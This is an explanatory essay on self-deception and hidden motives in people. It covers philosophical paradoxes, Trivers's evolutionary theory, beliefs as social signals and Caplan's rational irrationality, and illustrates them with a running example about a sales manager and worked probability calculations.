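# Self-deception and hidden motives as explanations for irrational belief and lasting disagreement

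## What do self-deception and hidden motive mean?

Self-deception is acquiring or keeping a false or unsupported belief because of a motive, despite having evidence or some awareness to the contrary. A hidden motive is a goal that shapes a person's actions or beliefs without the person acknowledging it, often even privately. Philosophers have worried about self-deception since Plato. More recently, psychologists, biologists, economists and political scientists have used both ideas to try to explain why people hold beliefs that flatter them or suit their interests, and why informed people so often argue at length without getting closer to agreement. These fields use different terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), philosophers dispute virtually every aspect of self-deception, including its definition.

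Dana manages a sales team at a software firm that pays commission, and she earns a share of whatever the team brings in. The finance department wants to move everyone to flat salaries. Dana sincerely believes that commission is best for the whole firm, not only for the sales team, even though she has read two internal reviews which found that customers signed in the end-of-quarter rush tend to cancel. Suppose that finance is right and commission does the firm more harm than good. What explains Dana's mistake?

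### Five things that look alike

If Dana agreed with the reviews but told the board the opposite, she would simply be lying. The philosopher Donald Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, held that a liar needs only two intentions: to represent herself as believing what she does not, and to hide that intention from her hearer. On this account, nobody can literally lie to herself, because she would have to act on an intention without recognising that she had it.

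Or suppose the firm sends round a questionnaire, and Dana ticks "strongly agree" next to a statement in praise of commission. She has doubts about the statement, but her team is in a fight with finance and she wants to support her team. This is expressive responding, which means showing support for a side by giving a survey answer one does not believe. Dana need not hope to fool anyone. Her colleagues may correctly read her answer as a show of support, in which case it misleads only the researcher who counts it as a belief.

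Honest error is also different. Davidson tells a story about hiring a guide in Amboseli, Kenya, and assuming she was a man. He later remarked to a companion on the guide's high voice, skirt and unusual name, Helen, and the companion pointed out that the guide was a woman. Davidson had plenty of evidence but had made a silly assumption. He had no stake in the matter and had never considered the right answer and rejected it. Dana would be in the same position if she had misread a column in a spreadsheet and would happily correct herself once someone showed her the mistake.

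Motivated reasoning is seeking, weighing or remembering evidence in a way biased by the wish to reach a certain conclusion. Dana does this when she combs the cancellation reviews for mistakes but skims the reports that praise her team. Motivated reasoning can end in self-deception, but it doesn't have to. The reviews may be so good that she accepts them anyway, or she may reach a conclusion that happens to be true. She has deceived herself when the process leaves her with a false or unsupported belief that goes against her own evidence.

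### Two paradoxes

The word "self-deception" suggests a comparison with ordinary deception, in which one person tricks another. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, traced the classic puzzles to two assumptions that philosophers take from the ordinary case. They assume that deceivers know, or at least correctly believe, that what they are claiming is false, and that deceivers act intentionally.

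The first assumption produces the static paradox. As deceiver, Dana believes that commission harms the firm, but as victim she believes that it does not, and it is hard to see how one person can believe both a claim and its denial. Davidson distinguished holding two contradictory beliefs from believing a single contradiction. It is odd to believe that one is bald and also believe that one is not, but it is possible because people can hold two beliefs without putting them together. Davidson thought that nothing a person said or did could be good enough grounds for attributing to them the single belief that they are bald and not bald. An account of Dana's self-deception therefore has to explain how she keeps her two beliefs apart.

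The second assumption produces the dynamic paradox, which concerns how Dana came to deceive herself. To fool herself intentionally, she has to know her own plan. But a trick rarely works on a victim who knows the plan, and it is hard to see why it would work better when trickster and victim are the same person. A few philosophers have concluded that self-deception in this sense is impossible. Baghramian and Nicholson, in *The Puzzle of Self-Deception*, count Mary Haight and David Kipp among them.

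People can deceive themselves on purpose if they have enough time and a bad memory. Mele imagines Ike, a forgetful prankster who writes in his own diary that he was brilliant in class that day, knowing this is false and counting on forgetting it. Weeks later he reads the entry and believes it. He has deceived himself without ever holding contradictory beliefs at the same time. Ike's case is very different from that of Dana, who has made no such plan and forgotten nothing.

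### Divided minds

Some answers keep both assumptions and divide the mind so that both can be true. Davidson's example is Carlos, who is about to take a driving test. He has failed twice and his instructor is discouraging, but he knows the examiner personally and has faith in his own charm. He sees that the evidence as a whole points to failure, and this thought is painful. He therefore has a good reason to want to believe he will pass, and he sets about making himself believe it, perhaps just by pushing the bad evidence into the background.

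On Davidson's analysis, a person deceives herself about a claim when three conditions hold. Her evidence leads her to believe that the claim is more likely true than not. That belief moves her to do something intended to make herself believe the opposite. The original belief then persists alongside the new one and helps to sustain it. Carlos has to keep believing that he will probably fail, because that belief drives his effort to think otherwise.

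Wanting to avoid pain is reasonable, and so is doing something about it. Davidson thought the irrational step was drawing a boundary within the mind and putting the requirement of total evidence behind it. This requirement is the rule that one should believe whichever hypothesis all of one's relevant evidence best supports. Carlos's wish for comfort causes him to set the rule aside, but is not a reason for doing so. Davidson held that irrationality always involves a mental cause that is not a reason for what it causes.

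David Pears, a British philosopher, divided the mind more deeply, into sub-systems, one of which can act as an agent in its own right. *When three is one*, a review of Pears in the London Review of Books, compares the idea to a psyche run by a committee whose members are each rational but whose decisions may be very irrational. Davidson objected that Pears's self-deceiver has to forget or conceal how he came by his belief, and so ends up in a pleasantly consistent frame of mind. He may have succeeded in deceiving himself, but it is then unclear whether anything about his state of mind is still irrational.

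Both views risk a regress. If one part of Dana can deceive another, the parts seem to be little people, who might deceive themselves too and need parts of their own. Davidson avoided this regress by denying that the parts are agents. He treated the boundaries between them as "conceptual aids" to describing irrationality coherently, which nobody finds by looking inward. But then it is not obvious how much a boundary explains, because saying that one separates two of Dana's beliefs comes close to repeating that Dana fails to connect them.

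### Doing without the inner deceiver

Mele rejected both assumptions. People can deceive without meaning to and without disbelieving what they say. Mele once told his son that the son's keys were on the desk, wrongly believing that they were, and so deceived him in one ordinary sense of the word. Mele argued that self-deception is more like this than like a confidence trick. A desire biases how a person handles evidence, which leads to a false belief.

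Mele lists four common ways people deceive themselves. Dana may misread evidence against her view as not counting against it ("those customers would have cancelled anyway"). She may misread it as support, deciding that finance would not attack commission so hard unless it were working. She may focus on last year's record quarter instead of the reviews. Or she may gather evidence selectively, calling three loyal customers and none of those who left. None of this requires her to believe that commission is bad for the firm, or to intend to believe that it is good.

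On Mele's account, a person enters self-deception in acquiring a belief if:

1. the belief is false;
2. a motive biases how the person treats data that bear, or seem to bear, on whether it is true;
3. this biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in the normal way rather than by some freak chain of events;
4. the data the person has at the time support the opposite belief more strongly.

These conditions are jointly sufficient, but Mele does not think the fourth is necessary. If Dana had avoided the reviews, the evidence she had might well favour commission, yet she would still seem self-deceived. The conditions also cover only acquiring a belief. Dana may have had good grounds for hers ten years ago and deceived herself only later, by holding on to it.

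Several critics replied that the conditions should include tension, such as nagging doubt. Another raised the case of a hungry cat that mistakes a noise for the sound of its food bowl. Hunger biases the cat's perception, but few would call the cat self-deceived. In *When Are We Self-Deceived?*, Mele (2012) responded by adding two conditions to the list. The person consciously believes that there is a significant chance of being wrong, and the belief comes from reflective reasoning that the person mistakenly takes to be properly directed. Mele still denies that tension is necessary. The longer list simply covers a narrower set of cases that fewer philosophers will dispute.

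A harder objection is that people want many things to be true but deceive themselves about only some of them. Dana, for example, deceives herself about commission but not about her health. William Talbott argued that a hidden intention must be present in the first case and absent in the second. Mele replies that something must then explain why she formed the intention in only one case, and that this might explain the bias directly. His reply seems right, since appealing to a hidden intention leaves the selectivity unexplained.

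Mele's own explanation draws on psychological work on the consequences of errors. People demand less evidence for a conclusion when wrongly accepting it would do them little harm and wrongly rejecting it would do them a lot. If Dana wrongly decides that commission is good, most of the harm falls on the firm. If she wrongly decides that it is bad, she gives up income for nothing. So she accepts the first conclusion on less evidence, without ever calculating any of this. The same idea covers what Mele calls twisted cases, such as the jealous husband who believes on thin evidence that his wife is unfaithful, though he wants it to be false. For him, wrongly trusting her may be the worse mistake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* reports José Luis Bermúdez's objection that people whose motives lead them to require less evidence in this way do not always end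 up deceiving themselves. This is a fair objection to the explanation as a complete theory, but it gives little support to the idea of an inner deceiver, since it is no easier to predict when one would act.

Mele's position is stronger, mainly because we already know that people handle evidence in biased ways, but not that they have hidden intentions to deceive themselves. We lose little by leaving such intentions out of the explanation. Even the biologist Robert Trivers's theory that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better does not require them to secretly know the truth.

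### Proximate and distal motives

So far "motive" has meant something in Dana's head. Much of the writing on hidden motives uses the word more broadly, and the literature doesn't always distinguish the two senses. In *Self-deception Beyond Speculation*, Moldoveanu and Visu-Petra (2025) complain that self-deception researchers use "motivation", "mechanism" and "function" interchangeably.

A proximate motive is the goal that moves a person to act in the moment, while a distal motive is the benefit that made evolution or culture favour the behaviour. The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote *The Elephant in the Brain* with Kevin Simler, is mostly concerned with distal motives. In *Hidden Motives*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting with the philosopher Agnes Callard, he describes hypocrisy as a gap between the distal motives that shaped a behaviour and the proximate motives people present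 themselves as having.

Callard objected, using sex as an example. Sexual desire presumably evolved because it leads to children, but many people want sex and do not want children. Callard said that being told about evolution does not help explain the desire itself. Hanson replied that the distal explanation, about why the desire evolved, accounts for details that the proximate one leaves arbitrary, such as whom people find attractive. He added that people offer their proximate motive as though it were all anyone needed to know.

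Both explanations can be right, but a good distal explanation does not by itself show that anyone is self-deceived. A person can be ignorant of why evolution favoured a desire, just as she can be ignorant of what her spleen does. To show that she is self-deceived, one also needs to show that she holds a false or unsupported belief about her reasons, and that some motive keeps it in place.

Dana's avowed motive is the good of the firm. She may also have a proximate motive that she does not admit, which is to protect her income. There may be a distal motive too, if people whose sincere convictions matched their interests tended to win arguments and the habit of forming such convictions spread as a result. Different evidence bears on each motive. If Dana moved to a job with a fixed salary and soon came to share finance's view, that would suggest that money had been biasing her judgement, but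 it would be almost no evidence for or against the evolutionary explanation.

### Priors and posteriors

Beliefs also come in degrees, which studies of disagreement usually express as probabilities. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before taking in a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. Bayesian updating is revising the prior into the posterior by the rules of probability.

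Say that Dana gives a probability of 0.8 to the claim that commission is best for the firm. Tom, in finance, gives it 0.4. The firm now tries flat salaries in one region for a year, and revenue there holds up. Dana and Tom agree about how telling this is. If commission really were best, the chance of such a result would be 0.2. If it were not, the chance would be 0.6. To find the posterior, multiply the prior by the chance of the result if the claim is true, then divide by the overall chance of the result:

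Dana: (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.16 / 0.28 ≈ 0.57

Tom: (0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.08 / 0.44 ≈ 0.18

Both rightly lose confidence in commission, but the gap between them barely narrows, from 40 percentage points to 39. So two people can respond correctly to the same evidence and remain far apart for a while. Their disagreement shrinks if the evidence keeps coming. After three independent trials with the same result, Dana's confidence is about 0.13 and Tom's is 0.02.

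Suppose Dana reads the first trial differently. She says the region has unusually loyal customers, so revenue might well have held up even if commission is best. She raises the chance of that from 0.2 to 0.5, and her posterior is 0.77, only slightly below where she started. This could be ordinary motivated reasoning. It could also be true that the customers are loyal and that Dana knows the region better than Tom does. The arithmetic is the same either way, so it is very difficult to detect a motive from how someone updates.

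Dana and Tom have been arguing for two years. They have read the same reviews and sat through the same presentations. Each knows that the other disagrees, and knows that the other knows it. Dana can predict what Tom will say when she brings up the loyal customers, and Tom can predict her reply. This should trouble them more than it does. Tom is no fool and presumably has reasons for his opinion, so Dana should treat it as some evidence, and he should do the same with hers. Both already expect the other to be unpersuaded at the next meeting, so they could allow for that today. Yet they have stayed roughly where they were, each fairly sure that the other is the biased one. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson have argued that disagreements of this kind are a sign of self-deception, though there are other explanations to consider.

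## Why would a mind hide its motives from itself?

It seems Dana would do better with an accurate view of commission, whatever she chose to tell the board. She could lie when lying helped her and still plan her own affairs around the truth. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers suggested why minds might not work this way in one sentence of his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. He proposed that natural selection favours some self-deception because it makes deceit harder for others to spot. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception* (2011) that this sentence might have the highest "ratio of profundity to words" in the history of the social sciences.

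Trivers rejected the assumption that better minds must be more accurate. *Why You Do What You Do*, a Time story about the then-new field of sociobiology, quotes him calling that assumption "a very naive view of mental evolution". In the same story, the zoologist Richard Alexander says that selection has probably worked against people becoming conscious of their own selfish motives.

### From deceiving others to deceiving oneself

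Trivers began with deception among animals. An animal that scares off a rival with a false signal gains at the rival's expense. Selection therefore favours animals that spot false signals well, which in turn favours deceivers that give less away. In people, much of what gives a liar away comes from knowing that she is lying. She may be nervous, or stiff from trying not to look nervous, or slow because she is keeping a story straight. Someone who believes her own story has none of these problems, so she should be more persuasive.

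In a review of Trivers's book *The Folly of Fools*, the evolutionary psychologist Robert Kurzban (2012) calls the mechanism "belief copying". Suppose two animals are competing for food, and each will back down if the other seems strong enough. An animal that overestimates its own strength may pass the mistake on to its opponent and win the food without a fight.

Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel developed the idea at length in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011), and added two benefits. Lying takes mental effort, which a person saves if she believes what she is saying. People also punish deliberate deceit more harshly than honest mistakes. If the board later learns about the cancellations, Dana can truthfully say that she believed what she told them.

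Some invented numbers show how this could work. Say that winning over the board is worth 10 to Dana. If she lies, there is a 30% chance that the board finds her out, which would cost her 20. If she is sincere, the chance that the board discovers the truth falls to 20%, and it forgives her more easily, so discovery costs her only 5. Her expected gains are:

Lying: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

Sincere: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7

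Self-deception is therefore better for Dana than lying if the harm from her false belief in the rest of her life is less than 6. Most objections to Trivers amount to disputing one of these numbers.

Von Hippel and Trivers thought that people deceive themselves in much the same ways they deceive others. Dana could mislead Tom by keeping a review from him, and mislead herself by not reading it. People deceive themselves through biased search and interpretation, which Mele also describes, and through biased memory. Dana might read about the cancellations and later hardly remember them. To explain how one person can be both deceiver and deceived, von Hippel and Trivers pointed to divisions that psychologists already recognised, such as the one between conscious and unconscious memory. For example, Dana might sell her shares in the firm without consciously thinking that it was in trouble.

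### The press secretary

Kurzban has a different picture of the deceived self, in which the mind consists of many specialised systems, or modules, that share only some of their information. In an excerpt from his book *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite*, Kurzban (2011) guesses that the conscious modules do relatively little of the mind's work. Vision takes an enormous amount of computation, but people experience only the scene in front of them. He suspects that decisions are similar, and that the conscious modules receive the information they need for their own functions and perhaps little more.

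Kurzban compares one of these modules to a government's press secretary, whose job is to present its actions in a good light. A press secretary who doesn't know about a scandal can deny it sincerely. In a talk reported by Zócalo Public Square, Kurzban said that some parts of the mind "are designed to be ignorant".

If Kurzban is right, the static paradox is much less troubling. One module can store the fact that customers are cancelling while another produces Dana's speech to the board, and no single believer has to accept both a claim and its denial. But a real press secretary has colleagues who decide what to tell her, and something in Dana's brain has to do the same job. If that something knows the whole truth and schemes to hide it, we are again explaining her mind by putting little people inside her head. Mele's account offers a way to avoid this. If Dana needs less evidence for conclusions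 that would do her little harm if they were wrong, unwelcome facts will tend not to reach her conscious mind, even though nothing in her decided to keep them out.

In Simler and Hanson's version, the press secretary defends people against the charge of breaking their group's rules. In *Why we have to lie to ourselves*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin and Harris (2018) asked Hanson why people don't just admit their real motives, since most are perfectly reasonable. Hanson answered that humans, unlike other animals, have norms, including one that anyone who sees a violation should do something about it. Many norms are about motives. For example, it is acceptable to hit someone by accident but not on purpose. People therefore watch each other's motives closely and keep a good account of their own ready.

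A person gains by being selfish when everyone else restrains their selfishness, provided that nobody can prove it. It helps if she doesn't know she is being selfish. *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018) describes self-deception as "a ploy our brains use to look good while behaving badly".

This version has an advantage over the original. Being wrong about whether commission works could hurt Dana badly, because she has to plan around it, but being wrong about why she supports it hurts her much less, since few of her decisions depend on knowing that. Other people also find it harder to check her motives than her facts. So if minds hide anything from themselves for strategic reasons, motives are a good candidate. But the two kinds of error are hard to separate, because Dana can't easily believe she is acting for the good of the firm unless she also believes commission is good for it.

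Hanson grants that people vary in how much they know about their own motives, and that they are often more candid in a bar than on a stage. He also grants that the motives they give are partly real, and compares them to the excuse that the dog ate one's homework, which works only because dogs sometimes do eat homework. He claims only that the hidden motive is usually the larger one. This qualification is sensible, but it makes the general thesis hard to refute, because almost any behaviour fits some mixture of the two motives. In *The Elephant in the Brain*, Simler and Hanson apply the thesis to institutions such as medicine, education and charity, and their case depends heavily on how well the thesis explains the details of each.

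### Can people spot a liar?

Trivers's argument requires audiences to be good enough at catching liars that a speaker gains by believing her own claims. But when the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled laboratory experiments on lie detection in 2006, they found that people distinguished lies from truths correctly about 54% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. If Dana can lie to the board with little risk of being caught, she has little reason to deceive herself first.

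Von Hippel and Trivers replied that these experiments make lying unusually easy. The liars are typically strangers to their judges, they have little to lose, and the judges can't question them. Board members who have known Dana for years and can cross-examine her may do much better. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that people in ordinary life catch liars by their manner. In 2002 Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked students how they had discovered that someone had lied to them. Most had learned the truth later, from other people or from physical evidence, and very few had relied on the liar's behaviour alone.

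These findings weaken Trivers's original idea, which was about signs of lying, more than they weaken the argument about punishment. Suppose that the board cannot read Dana's face at all and has a 20% chance of learning the truth later, whether she is lying or sincere. Lying is now worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, while sincerity is still worth 7. Sincerity keeps half of its original advantage, and that half comes entirely from milder punishment. The argument about punishment seems to deserve more weight than it usually gets.

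Even where signs of lying matter, people can hide them without believing the lie. Aldert Vrij, who studies deception, argued in a 2011 commentary that some people have the acting skill and self-control to tell a convincing lie they don't believe. David Dunning suggested in another commentary that people might deceive well by not caring what the truth is. Dana, for example, may never have asked herself whether commission is good for the firm. She would then have no contrary belief to conceal and no false belief to mislead her. Von Hippel and Trivers can treat some of this indifference as biased search, but only if Dana has a motive for not asking.

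Another difficulty is that audiences evolve too. In his commentary *Understanding self-deception demands a co-evolutionary framework* (2011), Steven Gangestad points out that selection should favour listeners who resist claims that self-deception has inflated. Tom is already such a listener. He thinks Dana is sincere, but her sincerity does little to persuade him because he knows how she is paid. If all listeners were like Tom, self-deception would no longer give speakers an advantage. The theory can still hold if most sincere speakers are worth believing, because listeners would then lose a lot by discounting sincerity in general. But that limits how common self-deception can be, or at least how far it can stray from the truth.

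In *Reflections on self-deception*, their reply to the commentaries, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) took up ten questions, including how well people detect deception and whether self-deception has costs. They concluded that none required major changes to the theory.

### The cost of being wrong

Kurzban complains in his review that Trivers gives little theoretical attention to how false beliefs harm the people who hold them, even though *The Folly of Fools* is full of examples. In one, the pilot of Air Florida Flight 90, which crashed in 1982, underestimated the danger of ice on the wings. Kurzban agrees that the pilot was too optimistic, but asks whom this optimism was meant to fool. He also discusses Trivers's example of a man who wrongly thinks a woman is interested in him and ends up with more partners as a result. The false belief helps the man by making him persistent, but it can just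 as easily keep him from noticing someone who does like him.

One defence is that self-deception doesn't erase the truth. If Dana's unconscious memory keeps an accurate record, she might draw on it when she needs to, or recover it once the board has voted, which would limit the damage. Pinker thinks self-deception requires the mind to have both an accurate and an inaccurate representation, with the part that holds the accurate one controlling what information reaches the other part. A faulty thermostat doesn't qualify because it has only an inaccurate reading.

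But von Hippel and Trivers deny that self-deception requires two representations, since someone who avoids bad news never forms the accurate one. This lets the theory cover more cases but weakens the defence. If Dana never read the reviews, she has no accurate record to fall back on, and her mistake can harm her as much as any other. So the theory is most plausible where the truth remains available somewhere or where the believer has little use for it.

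In another defence of Trivers, Kurzban suggests that a readiness to believe persuasive falsehoods may have helped our ancestors in their small societies but may misfire today. The pilot's ancestors, for example, never had to judge the ice on a wing. This explanation is possible, but it could be used to explain away almost any harmful example, so it needs independent evidence about how much harm false beliefs used to do.

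### Self-deception without an audience

Many psychologists think self-deception helps people even when nobody else is around. It might keep them motivated, for instance. Pinker argues that this doesn't make evolutionary sense, and compares self-deception to misadjusting a thermometer. Suppose you keep dressing too warmly. You could adjust the thermometer to read 70°F when it is really 65°F. But then it will read 35°F when it is 30°F, and you will leave your potted plants outside to freeze. It is better to leave the thermometer alone and change your rule about when to put on a sweater.

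Optimistic self-deception is also unnecessary for taking worthwhile risks. Suppose a venture has a 35% chance of success and is worth trying at those odds. A mind that acts only when it thinks the chance is above 50% would have to deceive itself before trying, but one with a 30% threshold could try while judging the odds correctly. Pinker sees no reason why evolution would favour self-deception over a lower threshold, because the false estimate can also spoil other decisions. Changing the threshold can't replace self-deception when the aim is to deceive others, because what the audience sees depends on what the deceiver believes.

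The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole have the best reply to Pinker that I­ know of.

*Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002) points out that people can't always change their decision rule, because they are in a different position when they make a plan than when they have to carry it out. Suppose that in January Dana considers studying for a professional exam. She values the effort of studying in March at 40 and the later benefit of passing at 100. If she studies, her chance of passing is 0.6, so the expected benefit is 60 and the plan looks good in January. In March, however, she gives anything in the future only half its value. The expected benefit now feels like 30, which is less than the effort of 40, so she doesn't study.

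Suppose Dana has forgotten a bad practice test and thinks her chance is 0.9. In March the benefit feels like 45, so she studies, as she wanted to in January, because forgetting has made up for her impatience. But if her real chance were 0.3, the same overconfidence would lead her to put in an effort of 40 for an expected benefit of 30. And if she knows that she tends to forget her failures, she will trust her confidence less. Bénabou and Tirole's model includes both limits.

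Their model explains how a person with this weakness can gain from a false belief, but not why people evolved the weakness instead of becoming more patient. This is Pinker's question in another form, though impatience may well have had benefits of its own.

Comfort is the oldest explanation. Davidson's Carlos, dreading his driving test, wants to stop feeling bad. The economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker showed in 2005 why a little false comfort can do more good than harm. People enjoy looking forward to good things, and this pleasure grows roughly in proportion to their optimism. The harm to their decisions at first grows much more slowly, because a choice that is slightly off the best one is usually almost as good. If a bias of size b brings pleasure worth b and does harm worth 5b², then a bias of 0.1 brings 0.1 of pleasure and 0.05 of harm. A bias of 0.4 brings 0.4 of pleasure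 and 0.8 of harm, so the best amount of self-deception is small but not zero.

But natural selection does not reward pleasure as such, and it could presumably have made people calmer without giving them false beliefs. The comfort theory works best where worry damages a person's health and she can do nothing useful about its cause. Elsewhere, it may explain something different from what Trivers's theory explains. Comfort could be Carlos's immediate motive, while persuasion is the evolutionary reason that flattering beliefs are comforting.

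McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, in *Protesting too much*, suggest that self-deceivers are often also sending signals to themselves. People judge their own character partly by what they say and do, so Dana might keep declaring that she is fighting for the whole firm to keep seeing herself as that sort of person. This would explain why some self-deceivers repeat themselves almost ritually, and why what they say so often differs from what they seem to believe. Such people are poor examples of Trivers's theory, because someone who protests too much is not very convincing to others.

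Von Hippel and Trivers can answer that little of this bias is private. They argue that unwarranted confidence brings many social advantages, so even optimism about an exam may impress someone. They are probably right, but if any visible bias counts as persuasion, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

### A bias with no purpose

Self-deception may have no purpose. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued in his 2011 commentary that the biases von Hippel and Trivers describe are by-products of other features of the mind. People tend to think well of themselves, reason by looking for support for what they already think, and have little access to their unconscious processes. Together, these tendencies would give Dana a flattering and mistaken view of commission even if none of her ancestors ever gained anything from such mistakes.

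Kurzban's own picture of the mind lends this view some support. If conscious modules receive only the information they need, then people will be ignorant of many of their motives even when nothing is hiding them, just as they are ignorant of how they see.

But ignorance alone would not explain why people's mistakes about their motives are so often flattering. If Dana were only guessing at her motives, she should sometimes think herself greedier than she is. Mercier can appeal to the general tendency to think well of oneself, but that tendency needs an explanation too, and an obvious candidate is that it helps people impress others. The theories differ more clearly about what happens when the audience changes. If people deceive themselves in order to persuade others, they should become more biased when they have someone to persuade. Experimenters can test this by paying some people to argue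 a case and leaving others with nobody to convince.

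## Can a belief serve as a social signal, and is it then sincerely held?

Trivers's self-deceiver gains when her listeners come to share her false belief. A belief can also help its holder without persuading anyone. When Dana defends commission over lunch, her sales team already thinks it is good for the firm. But they learn that she is on their side, and they may trust her more for it. Her belief then works as a social signal, something observable that changes what others believe about a person's abilities, loyalties or intentions.

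### What makes a signal credible

If Dana tells her team that she is loyal, her words are weak evidence, because a manager planning to defect to finance could say the same thing just as easily. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence used education as an example to work out what stronger evidence would require.

Suppose able workers are worth 2 to an employer and less able workers are worth 1, but employers can't tell them apart. For an able worker, the effort of a year of schooling is as bad as losing 0.5 in wages. For a less able worker, it is as bad as losing 1. Employers offer a wage of 2 to anyone with a year and a half of schooling and 1 to everyone else. That much schooling is as bad as losing 0.75 for an able worker, so she goes to school to earn 1 more, but it is as bad as losing 1.5 for a less able worker, so he doesn't go. Employers can therefore tell who is able, even if the school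 teaches nothing. If they had required only half a year, both kinds of worker would have gone, and employers would have learned nothing about ability.

A signal is credible when sending it is worthwhile for people who have the quality it is meant to show, but not for people who lack it. Even a burdensome signal is not credible if people without the quality send it too. Biologists have used similar reasoning to explain the peacock's tail, an example also mentioned in Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling*. The tail is heavy and easy for predators to spot, so a peacock that survives with one is probably healthy.

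People, like peacocks, can signal without understanding how signalling works. *Explaining costly religious practices* points out that a signalling model needs only payoffs and some process that moves the players towards behaviour with higher payoffs, which can be natural selection or ordinary learning. Dana could learn to signal her loyalties just by noticing, without much thought, which remarks people like.

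### Beliefs with an audience

In "Beliefs as signals" (2017), the philosopher Eric Funkhouser applies signalling theory to belief and argues that some beliefs also, or mainly, serve to influence other people. Philosophers usually treat beliefs as maps that help people get what they want, and that are more useful when accurate. In *Thoughts for Sale* (2022), a short version for a Cardiff University blog, Funkhouser compares the mind to the bakeries where his father worked, where production staff made good bread and sales staff got shops to buy it. People likewise need accurate beliefs, but they also have to "sell" their beliefs to others who judge them by what they believe.

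People work out what others believe from their words, behaviour and facial expressions, and treat them accordingly. An employer may hire an applicant for believing in himself. A belief can therefore spread because others welcome it, whether or not it is true. In *The Signaling Mind*, Funkhouser recounts how he came to this view and describes it as a generalisation of Trivers's. Other people may treat Dana differently because of her belief, even if they never come to share it.

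A belief is a signal in Funkhouser's sense only if the person holds it because it communicates something to others. A doctor can tell from Dana's cough that she is ill, but she doesn't cough to inform the doctor. Similarly, Tom can tell from her opinion of commission that she works in sales, but he could do so even if she had formed it just by talking to salespeople all day. Funkhouser suggests that someone might believe in the Trinity only because it communicates a Christian identity. That is possible, but a child who heard about the Trinity from parents she trusted would also end up believing in it and looking Christian, without any signalling.

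In *Socially adaptive belief*, the philosopher Daniel Williams defends the broader hypothesis that people form some beliefs because they unconsciously expect others to reward them for it. He argues that others often do reward unfounded beliefs and punish reasonable ones. Such a belief need not signal anything. Dana, for example, might lose her doubts about commission simply because her team goes quiet whenever she mentions them. Williams uses the hypothesis to explain several things that psychologists usually study separately, including flattering illusions about oneself and identity-protective cognition, which is motivated reasoning that keeps a person's beliefs in line with her group's.

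In *Crony Beliefs*, a 2016 essay on his blog Melting Asphalt, Simler imagines a property company in a corrupt town that hires the mayor's nephew. The nephew is bad at his job, but the company keeps him to please the mayor. Simler thinks that brains similarly keep some beliefs, which he calls crony beliefs, because they make a good impression, while they keep merit beliefs because these guide action well. A crony belief can still be true, just as a crony hire can be competent, and brains keep many beliefs for both reasons.

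Simler suggests identifying crony beliefs by how people treat them. If a neighbour tells him that his daughter's football match starts at five, not six, he is grateful. But people defend their crony beliefs. They get angry when challenged, express more confidence than the evidence justifies, bring the beliefs up unprompted and are reluctant to bet on them. Simler then accuses his readers of holding a crony belief about climate change, whichever side they take, because hardly anyone's own fortunes depend on being right about it.

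This accusation goes too far. Most people have no practical use for their beliefs about dinosaurs either, but they get them from reasonable sources and don't mind being corrected. When a belief has no practical use, its holder has one less reason to be accurate, but Simler also needs evidence that social rewards shaped the belief before he can call it a crony. His other signs, such as anger, are better evidence of this, though people might also get angry about climate change because they think a great deal is at stake.

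### Why an absurd belief might show more loyalty

A mother who believes her son is innocent despite a video of him committing the crime shows how attached she is to him. If he had a good alibi, the same belief would show only that she can follow evidence. Simler mentions this kind of loyalty, and the same reasoning applies to groups.

Suppose that half the newcomers to a political movement are loyal and half have joined for what they can get. Almost everyone, say 95% of each kind, believes that the movement's leader is a good speaker. Learning that a newcomer believes this leaves the chance that she is loyal at 50%. The movement also teaches that its leader has never made a mistake. If 60% of the loyal newcomers and 5% of the opportunists believe that, then the chance that a believer is loyal is:

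(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.30 / 0.325 ≈ 0.92

Opportunists might believe it less often for two reasons. Nobody would reach such a belief from the evidence alone, so a person needs some attachment to the leader to hold it. The belief also makes its holder look foolish to outsiders, which does little harm to someone who expects to spend her life in the movement, but a lot to someone who wants to keep other friends and employers available. As with schooling in Spence's model, the burden is heavier for the people whom the group wants to screen out.

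An absurd belief can signal loyalty, but it may also reveal that a person is gullible, which matters if the group needs competent members. It also stops working as a signal once everyone nearby shares it. In a village where everyone believes in witches, believing in them is no evidence of loyalty. The signaling argument therefore applies best to beliefs that outsiders mock and that members regularly have to defend to them. It explains much less well how the first members came to hold such a belief, since there was no group yet to reward them.

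### When error is cheap

A false belief can harm the person who holds it, which was the main difficulty for Trivers. The economist Bryan Caplan pointed out that this harm almost disappears in politics. His theory of rational irrationality, set out most fully in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), treats irrational belief like a good that people buy more of when the price falls. People find some beliefs more pleasant than others. They think carefully when a pleasant error would ruin them, but indulge in it when it would do them no harm. Caplan wanted to explain why voters are often both wrong and confident. Economists had long argued that voters have little reason to learn about politics, but ignorance alone should leave them unsure.

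Say that Dana's friends think high tariffs make a country richer, and that they are wrong. If the candidate who promises tariffs wins, Dana will lose $30,000 over her lifetime. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that the average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. At those odds, the expected cost to Dana of voting on her mistake is:

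$30,000 × 1/60,000,000 = $0.0005

That is a twentieth of a cent. If agreeing with her friends makes her evenings with them more pleasant, and she values that at just $5, the social reward is 10,000 times the cost. In the closest states, where they put the chance at about 1 in 10 million, the cost is still a third of a cent. But if Dana made a $30,000 mistake in choosing between two jobs, she would lose the full amount.

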